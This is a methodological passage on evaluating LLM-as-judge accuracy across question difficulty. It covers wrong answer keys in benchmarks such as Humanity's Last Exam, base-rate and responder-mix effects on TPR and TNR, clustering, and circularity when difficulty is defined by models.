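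Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that models could already answer, a rule that also favours questions with wrong answer keys. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions and found that about 29% had answers that conflict with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The exam's makers later ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%.

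Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts recheck all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, so not all 1,143 had wrong answer keys. Seven models originally scored between 8% and 20% on the text questions whose problem or answer was later corrected, compared with 20% to 40% on the full exam. After the corrections, the models scored between 43% and 52% on these questions, and each did better on them than on the revised exam as a whole.

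The flawed questions had looked especially hard, and most of that difficulty seems to have come from the flaws. But the experts used models' answers as supporting evidence, which may have biased the new answer keys towards answers that models give. Repeated failure by strong models could also prompt a second look at a question, so the audit was more likely to find flaws where models failed.

### Errors in marking against the key

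Even when the answer key is correct, the program or model that checks responses against it can make mistakes. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tested two answer-checkers on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems: Omni-Judge, a small model trained for the task, and GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model. For each of the five responders whose answers were checked, the two checkers disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems.

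Two mathematicians examined 100 of the disagreements about GPT-5's answers. They traced 14 to flaws in the dataset, including 11 wrong or incomplete reference answers. One problem is to find every pair of positive integers $(m,n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The reference answer lists four pairs, but $(9,2)$ also works, since 17 divides 85. In the other disagreements, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it failed to detect that a response was equivalent to the reference answer.

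Ballon and colleagues conclude that marking errors can stop benchmark scores from rising before the models have reached their limit. The same errors put wrong labels into the validation set used to test a judge, probably more often in the hard group.

### What wrong labels do to TNR

Suppose a fifth of the responses that a tester has marked incorrect are in fact correct. The judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 rejects 70% of the truly incorrect responses and 10% of the correct ones, so its measured TNR is

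$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

The judge is right to accept most of the mislabelled responses, but each acceptance counts against it.

The share of wrong labels could be higher than a fifth. Omni-Judge marked 16.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as incorrect, while GPT-5 mini marked only 10.1%. If GPT-5 mini was right, at least 39% of the answers that Omni-Judge marked incorrect were correct. With that share of wrong labels, the measured TNR would be about 0.46.

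Incomplete tests lower the measured TPR instead. If a tenth of the responses marked correct are really incorrect, this judge's measured TPR is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3$, or 0.84.

Wrong answer keys can also make a judge look worse on easy questions. Suppose difficulty comes from a subject label or the time experts need, and 5% of the keys are wrong in every group. Where 90% of responses are truly correct, 4.5% of all responses are correct but marked incorrect, and 10% are truly incorrect. Almost a third of the "incorrect" labels are then wrong, and the measured TNR is 0.51. Where only 20% of responses are truly correct, only 1% of all responses are correct but marked incorrect, and the measured TNR is 0.69. Grouping by pass rate would move the questions with wrong keys, and the error they cause, into the hard group.

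A tester can correct much of this error by rechecking the responses that the key marks incorrect and the judge accepts. If a fifth of 100 "incorrect" labels are wrong, there are 42 such responses, and 18 of them are correct. Relabelling those 18 brings the measured TNR to 0.71, close to the true 0.70. It is still slightly high because the two correct responses that the judge rejected are never rechecked and still count as incorrect. Checking a random sample of the judge's rejections would show whether such responses are common.

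### Who wrote the responses

Strong models write most of the correct responses to hard questions because weak models rarely solve them. Suppose one strong and one weak model answer every question equally often, and the judge's TNR and TPR for each model don't vary with question difficulty. The judge's TNR is 0.45 on the strong model's errors and 0.85 on the weak model's, consistent with Zhou and colleagues, who measured a lower TNR on stronger responders. Its TPR is 0.95 on the strong model's correct responses and 0.85 on the weak model's.

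| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model's solve rate | 95% | 40% |
| Weak model's solve rate | 80% | 5% |
| Strong model's share of correct responses | 54% | 89% |
| Strong model's share of incorrect responses | 20% | 39% |
| Judge's overall TPR | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Judge's overall TNR | 0.77 | 0.70 |

TNR falls by 7 points because more of the errors on hard questions come from the strong model. TPR rises, which could hide a real decline in how well the judge recognises correct responses to hard questions.

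A tester can avoid this by computing TPR and TNR for each responder and averaging them with the same weights in every group. The TNR in the example is then 0.65 for both easy and hard questions. Sampling equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses from every model, as Zhou and colleagues did where possible, has a similar effect. But if a weak model never solves a question, no weighting can show whether the judge would have accepted a correct response from that model.

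### What 78 questions can show

The hard band of the Korean exam benchmark, *KCSAT-ML*, has 78 problems. Suppose a tester collects one response to each, 16 correct and 62 incorrect, and the judge accepts 14 of the correct responses and rejects 43 of the incorrect ones. The table gives Wilson intervals, which are more reliable for small counts than the usual interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

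| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 62% to 82% |
| TNR | 69% | 57% to 79% |
| TPR | 88% | 64% to 97% |

The TPR interval is wide because it comes from only 16 responses, so the true TPR could be anywhere from barely better than chance to excellent. The accuracies that Ballon and colleagues report come from 4,181 problems, and their intervals are about one percentage point either way.

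A narrow confidence interval only rules out chance as an explanation for a fall in accuracy. If a judge's accuracy were 88% on the benchmark's 148 easy problems and 74% on its 78 hard ones, the 95% confidence interval for the 14-point fall would run from about 3 to 25 points. The fall would be statistically significant, even though a change in the base rate from 90% to 20% would explain all of it.

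### Several responses to one question

Collecting more responses per question narrows the confidence interval, but by less than it would if the responses were independent. A judge that misunderstands a question is likely to misjudge several responses to it, so a tester should treat those responses as a cluster. For a judge with 80% accuracy on 624 responses, eight to each of 78 questions, treating the responses as independent gives an interval of ±3.1 points. If the judge's errors on the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ responses to that question are worth $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight responses are worth about 2.6 independent ones and all 624 are worth about 201, so the interval is ±5.5 points.

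The judge in Zhu's study made 85 errors on 1,800 checklist verdicts, and three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the errors. Treating the verdicts as independent would give a 95% interval of about 3.7% to 5.7% for the error rate. Zhu instead drew 13 questions at random with replacement, kept all the responses to each, recomputed the error rate and repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 2.6% to 6.9%, about twice as wide. Even this interval may be too narrow, because 13 questions are few for this method.

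Clustering matters most for TPR on hard questions. If models solve only 20 of 78 questions, every correct response comes from those 20, and extra attempts at the other 58 may add nothing to the estimate.

Missing verdicts can also cluster on particular questions. The same judge produced unusable output for 30 of the 210 answers, including all 14 answers to each of two questions. With a pass mark of five points, its decisions were right for 92.8% of the answers with usable output, but for only 79.5% of all answers if missing decisions count as errors. Zhou and colleagues instead count an invalid verdict as half an acceptance, which pulls both TPR and TNR towards 0.5. If judges more often run out of room to reason on hard questions, either rule would make them look less accurate on those questions, so a tester should report the share of missing verdicts in each group.

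### Fixed bands or a continuous curve

Difficulty bands are easy to read, but their boundaries can determine where a breakdown seems to start. Suppose a judge's TPR is 0.9 on problems that up to 90% of students get wrong and 0.5 on anything harder. If problems are spread evenly across error rates and each has the same number of correct responses, a hard band that starts at an error rate of 75% has a TPR of 0.74. Starting the band at 85% lowers its TPR to 0.63. Neither figure is the TPR on any problem in the band, and both boundaries make the breakdown seem to start before the 90% error rate.

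Grouping questions into difficulty bands also loses information. If difficulty follows a bell curve and TPR changes steadily with it, splitting the questions at the median makes the trend about as hard to detect as discarding 36% of them would. Splitting them into three equal groups is equivalent to discarding about 21%.

A curve uses each question's own difficulty value $d_i$. For the correct responses, a tester can fit

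$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{accept}) = \alpha_r + f(d_i) + u_i$$

where $\alpha_r$ is a term for each responder $r$, $f$ is the effect of difficulty, and $u_i$ is a random shift that all responses to question $i$ share. Fitting the incorrect responses separately gives a curve for TNR. The separate fits keep the base rate out of the result, $\alpha_r$ adjusts for who wrote the responses, and $u_i$ allows for clustering.

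If $f$ is a straight line, it would turn the sudden drop at 90% into a gradual decline across the whole range. A spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, can follow the drop more closely, but it needs more questions and is least certain at the ends of the scale, including the end with the hardest questions. With 78 questions, a tester can probably estimate the general slope but not locate a sudden drop. Noisy difficulty values also flatten the curve, just as small human panels shrink the gap between groups, and no choice of $f$ corrects a wrong answer key.

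## Circularity when models define the difficulty

A wrong answer key or a change in the base rate can distort results under any difficulty measure. Circularity is a further problem that arises when the errors a tester wants to explain also helped determine which questions count as hard. This can happen when difficulty is measured using the judged responses, the judge's own solutions, the signal behind the proxy, or models related to the judge.

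### Sorting questions by the judged responses

Suppose every question in a validation set is equally hard, and a responder gets each one right half the time. The judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7. The responder answers each question once, the judge grades that response, and the tester labels the question hard if the response was wrong. The hard group then contains only incorrect responses, which the judge grades correctly 70% of the time, and the easy group contains only correct responses, which it grades correctly 90% of the time. The judge's measured accuracy is 20 points lower on the hard group, even though all the questions are equally hard.

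If the responder answers each question twice, the tester can sort the questions by one answer and have the judge rate the other. Half the judged responses in each group are then correct, and the judge's accuracy is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7$, or 80%, in both groups.

Judging more responses per question shrinks the false gap but doesn't remove it. Suppose each question has eight responses, and the tester calls it hard if at most three are correct and easy if at least five are. The judge's accuracy on those same eight responses is then about 76% in the hard group and 84% in the easy group. With 64 responses and a similar rule, the gap falls to about 2 points.

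TPR and TNR avoid this particular error. With eight responses per question, they stay at 0.9 and 0.7 in both groups, because the sorting changes only how many responses in each group are correct.

### Sorting questions by the judge's own solution

Sorting questions by what the judge did while reaching its verdict can distort TPR. Suppose a judge solves each question first and accepts a correct response exactly when its own solution is right. The questions are equally hard for the judge, which has a 60% chance of solving each one on any attempt. If the tester reads the judge's solution in its explanation and calls a question hard when that solution is wrong, the TPR is 0 on hard questions and 1 on easy ones. If the tester instead sorts the questions by whether the judge solves them in a separate attempt, the TPR is 0.6 in both groups.

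Real questions do differ. Suppose the judge solves half of the questions 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time:

| How the tester sorts the questions | TPR, easy group | TPR, hard group |
|---|---|---|
| By the solution inside the verdict | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| By one separate attempt | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| By the judge's true solve rate | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Using the solution inside the verdict to measure difficulty exaggerates the gap, and using a single separate attempt understates it because one attempt is a noisy measure. Averaging many separate attempts gives a result close to the one in the last row. The solution inside the verdict is still useful for finding out why the judge rejected a particular response, but not for identifying hard questions.

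### Sorting questions by the proxy's own signal

When the proxy is agreement between repeated answers, sorting questions by agreement removes most of what the proxy measures. Suppose agreement $C$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and the majority answer is correct with probability $C$. Over the whole set, the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In a group where agreement ranges from $m-h$ to $m+h$, it is

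$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h}{6m(1-m)}$$

With four equal groups, the AUROC is 0.69 in the two outer groups and 0.59 in the two middle ones. With ten groups, it ranges from 0.53 to 0.68. The formula produces both the low values and the higher AUROC in the outer groups, but a tester might conclude that agreement hardly works at any level of difficulty, or that it works best on the easiest and hardest questions.

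Fresh samples don't help much. If the tester draws 50 new answers from the same model and sorts the questions by how much those answers agree, the new agreement will be nearly the same as the old. The tester needs to group the questions by something else, such as human solve rates, to see what agreement adds. Judges have the same problem when testers use their split verdicts to pick the hard cases, as happened with the five models used to select VerifyBench's hard set.

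### Sorting questions by the judge's relatives

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors than unrelated models. A difficulty panel can therefore make the same mistakes as the judge even if the judge isn't in it.

Suppose unrelated models solve every question 60% of the time. Models in the judge's family share a misconception that makes them fail a fifth of the questions, and they solve the rest 75% of the time. The judge accepts a correct response if it can solve the question and rejects it otherwise. If five of the ten models in the panel are from the judge's family, the mean pass rate is 0.30 on the questions affected by the misconception and 0.675 on the others. The judge's TPR is then 0 on the hardest fifth and 0.75 on the rest. If all ten models are unrelated to the judge, every question has a pass rate of 0.60, so any grouping by difficulty is arbitrary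 and the TPR averages 0.60 in every group.

When the panel includes models from the judge's family, the tester finds questions on which the judge really does fail, but is likely to wrongly describe them as hard for models in general. A judge from another family would do no worse on them than on other questions. If the panel has no models from the judge's family, the results don't show this weakness at all. The 15 models that Zhou and colleagues used as responders, judges and panel include several members of each of four families, so some of the drop in TPR could come from weaknesses shared within a family.

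A model related to the judge may also have written the answer key. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in the MT-Bench benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. A judge that makes the same mistake as GPT-4 on one of these questions would appear more accurate than a judge that catches it.

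### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists had a similar problem when they studied confidence. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as which of two cities has more people, and rate how sure they are from 50% to 100%. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the share of correct answers. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

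Part of this effect can come from chance. Suppose 70% of people can answer each of 100 questions, and everyone reports 70% confidence on each. If 20 people answer each question, the share of right answers will vary by luck, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Splitting the questions at the median share gives a hard half with about 62% right answers and an easy half with about 78%. People then look 8 points overconfident on the hard half and 8 points underconfident on the easy half, although their confidence is right for every question. This happens because the same share of right answers is used both to sort the questions and to calculate overconfidence.

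If another 20 people answer the same questions, they will get about 70% right in both halves. This is regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly luck, so a repeat tends to fall closer to the average.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) made a related argument about random error in the ratings themselves. Studies that started from the true probability of an event had generally found underconfidence, while studies that started from people's stated confidence had found overconfidence. A model in which people have accurate beliefs but report them with random error can produce both patterns. For example, if average confidence is 75% and random error accounts for a fifth of the variance in the ratings, answers rated 95% will be right about 91% of the time.

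*Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) directly criticizes this argument. Another objection was that those who explained overconfidence by random error had changed the word's meaning and were no longer explaining what psychologists had set out to study. Later work offered a way to test whether a dataset shows more overconfidence than random error would produce. That seems the right approach, since showing that random error can cause overconfidence doesn't show that it caused all of it.

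Someone testing judges can check for this more easily than a psychologist can, because models are easy to rerun. Luck makes a breakdown look larger when it affects both the sorting and the result, as with the eight judged responses, and smaller when it affects only the sorting, as with three human solvers.

### How much disagreement explains

*KCSAT-ML* includes a test of circularity. Models answered the problems in two conditions, with and without reasoning. For each problem, the researchers measured how much the model families differed in correctness and used this disagreement to predict the models' average accuracy. Within the same condition, disagreement accounted for 79% of the variance in accuracy without reasoning and 77% with it. When disagreement in one condition was used to predict accuracy in the other, the figure fell to between 47% and 60%.

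The figures of 79% and 77% are very weak evidence about the problems, because disagreement, measured as the variance $p(1-p)$, is almost a restatement of the models' accuracy $p$. A straight line fitted to $p(1-p)$ would account for 94% of its variance if accuracy were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 across problems, but none of it if accuracy were spread evenly between 0 and 1, because disagreement would rise and then fall. The result therefore depends heavily on whether most models pass or fail.

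The remaining 47% to 60% is more interesting. In the same analysis, the five signals that don't come from models, including the students' error rate, together accounted for only 44% without reasoning and 42% with it. So the disagreement reflects something lasting about the problems, not just chance in one set of runs.

The factor common to both conditions may not be general difficulty. The two conditions use the same model families, and 26 of the 34 families use exactly the same weights in both. A misconception shared by several families, an ambiguous problem or a badly scanned figure could also affect both conditions. Some of the fall from 79% would probably have occurred even without circularity, because answering immediately and reasoning at length are different tasks.

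A cleaner test would keep the condition the same, split the model families in half, and measure disagreement in one half and accuracy in the other. Errors shared between families would remain, but no model would be used for both measurements.

The length of the models' answers raises a similar problem. It accounted for 50% of the variance in accuracy without reasoning and 56% with it. Models may write more because a problem is hard or because they have already gone wrong, and a tester who sorts questions by the length of the judge's own explanation can't tell which.

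### In defence of model-based difficulty

Using only human measures of difficulty would avoid this circularity, but they can miss problems that are hard for models. On a 2019 exam problem that 38% of students got wrong, GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct answer, 4, when told to answer directly. When it could reason first, it gave $4\sqrt{13}$ or 16 in all five attempts. A human scale would place this problem in the easy band, and a judge that made the same mistake would reject correct responses there. Such problems are uncommon. Among 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students missed, each model went from mostly right without reasoning to mostly wrong with it on between 4 and 11.

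If a judge fails because it can't solve the question, its own ability is a cause of its errors, so removing every trace of that ability from the difficulty measure also removes the explanation for those errors.

The study by Krumdick and colleagues provides the best evidence for this. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three experts marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged the rest, with a majority vote over five runs.

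The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts, split by whether the judge's own answer to the question had been right.

| Judge | No reference, own answer right | No reference, own answer wrong | Expert reference, own answer right | Expert reference, own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
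| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with the experts on questions it had answered wrongly than on those it had answered correctly. Kappa depends on the base rate, which probably differs between the two groups of questions, but the gap also appeared when judges had to choose between one correct and one incorrect response, where the base rate is fixed. In that test, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. Phi-4's kappa was 0.67 and −0.08 respectively, so it did slightly worse than chance on questions it had answered wrongly.

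The grouping is partly circular. Questions are grouped by whether the judge answered them correctly, and the judge's answer seems to be one of the six responses it rates. That response is always correct in one group and always incorrect in the other. Krumdick and colleagues also found that models accept their own wrong responses more often than those of other models. Suppose a judge always accepts its own response and is right on 75% of the other five in both groups. Its accuracy is then 79% on questions it answered correctly and 62.5% on the others, a 17-point gap that comes entirely from rating its own response. Recomputing the table without each judge's own responses would show how much of the gap in the table remains.

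The columns with an expert reference are much stronger evidence, because the questions, responses and groups stay the same and only the reference changes. With the expert reference, GPT-4o's kappa on questions it had answered wrongly rose from 0.16 to 0.81, which is higher than its 0.59 on questions it had answered correctly. The responses therefore weren't especially hard to mark for a judge that had the right answer, which GPT-4o had lacked.

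In a further experiment, the researchers deliberately made the judges worse by giving them wrong reference answers. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with an expert's reference, and 0.21 when the expert's reference had been edited to be wrong. Correct answers written by GPT-4o worked nearly as well as the experts' answers, with a kappa of 0.61. The questions' difficulty did not change, so having a right or wrong solution must have caused the differences in kappa. However, a judge may rely more on a reference in its prompt than on its own working, so its own mistakes could have a smaller effect than a wrong reference.

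These judges all date from 2024. Newer models would answer more of the questions, leaving fewer unsolved, but that is no reason to expect them to judge answers to the unsolved questions better.

A judge's solve rate is a legitimate measure of difficulty as long as the tester measures it in separate attempts and leaves out the judge's own responses. The tester should then conclude that the judge fails on questions it can't solve, which is a narrower claim than saying it fails on hard questions.

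### A procedure for reducing circularity

A tester can remove the overlaps one at a time and recompute the judge's TPR and TNR after each step, using the same verdicts:

1. Sort the questions by separate attempts, never by the responses under judgment or by solutions inside the verdicts. This removes shared luck. It doesn't remove stable habits, since a model that prefers one wrong answer will usually give it again.
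2. Leave the judge out of the panel, and do the same for the responder if one model wrote all the responses. Relatives of both can still be in the panel.
3. Leave out the judge's whole family, including older versions and models that other groups have fine-tuned from it. Models from different companies still share errors, and some have learned from each other's outputs, so it isn't always clear where a family ends.
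4. Use a panel that contains none of the responders, judges or their relatives. Even this panel can fall for the same tempting wrong answers, and it can hide weaknesses that only the judge's family has.
5. Repeat the analysis with a human measure. This is independent of every model's errors, but it can flatten a real breakdown, and a question with missing information is hard for people as well.

The tester should report the result of every step, because the step at which a gap disappears helps explain it. If the gap disappears when the tester uses separate attempts, it was mostly luck. If it remains then but disappears when the tester excludes the judge's family, that family probably has a weakness of its own, which users of the judge need to know about. If it disappears only with the human measure, the models may share a weakness, or the human measure may be too noisy or too different to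 show the gap.

### The procedure on 10,198 finance questions

*FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this procedure to 10,198 multiple-choice questions in the style of two professional finance exams, the CFA for investment analysts and the FRM for risk managers. Seventeen models answered every question once, ten on their providers' servers and seven on the researchers' own machines. A question's score is the average of the two groups' pass rates, so each group has equal weight. Questions that score at most one third count as hard, and those that score at least two thirds count as easy.

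When Lin and colleagues report how one model does on the hard questions, they first recompute the difficulty bands from the other 16 models. This is necessary even with 17 models. Suppose all questions are equally hard, each model solves half of them independently, and all models have equal weight. A question counts as hard if at most 5 of the 17 models solve it. On average, 4.6 of the 17 models solve each of those questions, so each model appears to have an accuracy of 27% on the hard group and, by symmetry, 73% on the easy group. If the bands are computed without the tested model, its accuracy is 50% in both groups.

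Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes the bias smaller. In this benchmark, leaving out any one model gave scores that correlated at 0.983 or higher with the full scores. Like the similar check by Sun and colleagues, this shows that no single model controls the order, but not that the order is independent of the tested model's family. Seven of the 17 models come from OpenAI, so a test of GPT-5.6 Sol still uses bands in which other OpenAI models have more than a third of the weight.

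The weights also affect how many questions are hard:

| Weighting | Hard questions |
|---|---|
| All 17 models equally | 1,347 |
| Two groups equally: on providers' servers, run locally | 1,437 |
| Three groups equally: on providers' servers, general open-weight models, finance models | 1,727 |

The largest hard band has 28% more questions than the smallest. In the three-group version, the group of general open-weight models contains only two models, both from OpenAI, so each has a sixth of the total weight instead of a seventeenth. No weighting is neutral, because the weights determine which models' failures count as difficulty. A tester can at least choose the weights before seeing the judge's results and report whether the breakdown changes under another weighting.

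Leaving models out can't correct errors that all of them share. Lin and colleagues repeatedly split the 17 models into two random halves, and the difficulty scores from the two halves had an average rank correlation of 0.82. But some of that agreement comes from defects in the questions. Many exam questions refer to a table or case description shared by several questions, and the benchmark often lacks that material. Of the 1,437 hard questions, 372 (26%) have all the information needed to answer them. The highest accuracy by any model was 35% on the whole hard band and 55% on those 372.

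A judge that sees the same question without its table will also struggle, and a tester could easily mistake this for a failure on difficult finance questions. Changing the panel wouldn't help, since any other model would lack the table too.

The models also share wrong answers on complete questions. On the typical complete hard question, 92% of the wrong answers went to the same option, compared with about 60% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Lin and colleagues point out that exam writers design wrong options around plausible mistakes, so the agreement needn't mean that the models reason alike. Whatever the cause, a new panel would probably choose many of the same wrong options, and a judge might accept them.

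The benchmark has no solve rates for people, so the only human ordering of difficulty is the sequence of exam levels. Candidates take CFA Level III after Level II, yet 26% of the Level II questions are hard for the models, compared with 20% at Level III. Most of this reversal seems to come from the missing tables and case descriptions rather than from a difference in what models and people find hard. Level III's share of the 372 complete hard questions is nearly twice its share of the whole benchmark, while Level II's share is about three quarters of its share of the whole benchmark.

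Lin and colleagues measured the extent of the problem by reading 30 questions from each difficulty band. Information was missing from 1 of the easy questions, 5 of the medium ones and 17 of the hard ones. A tester who finds that a proxy breaks down on a hard group can also read 30 questions from that group before trying another panel.
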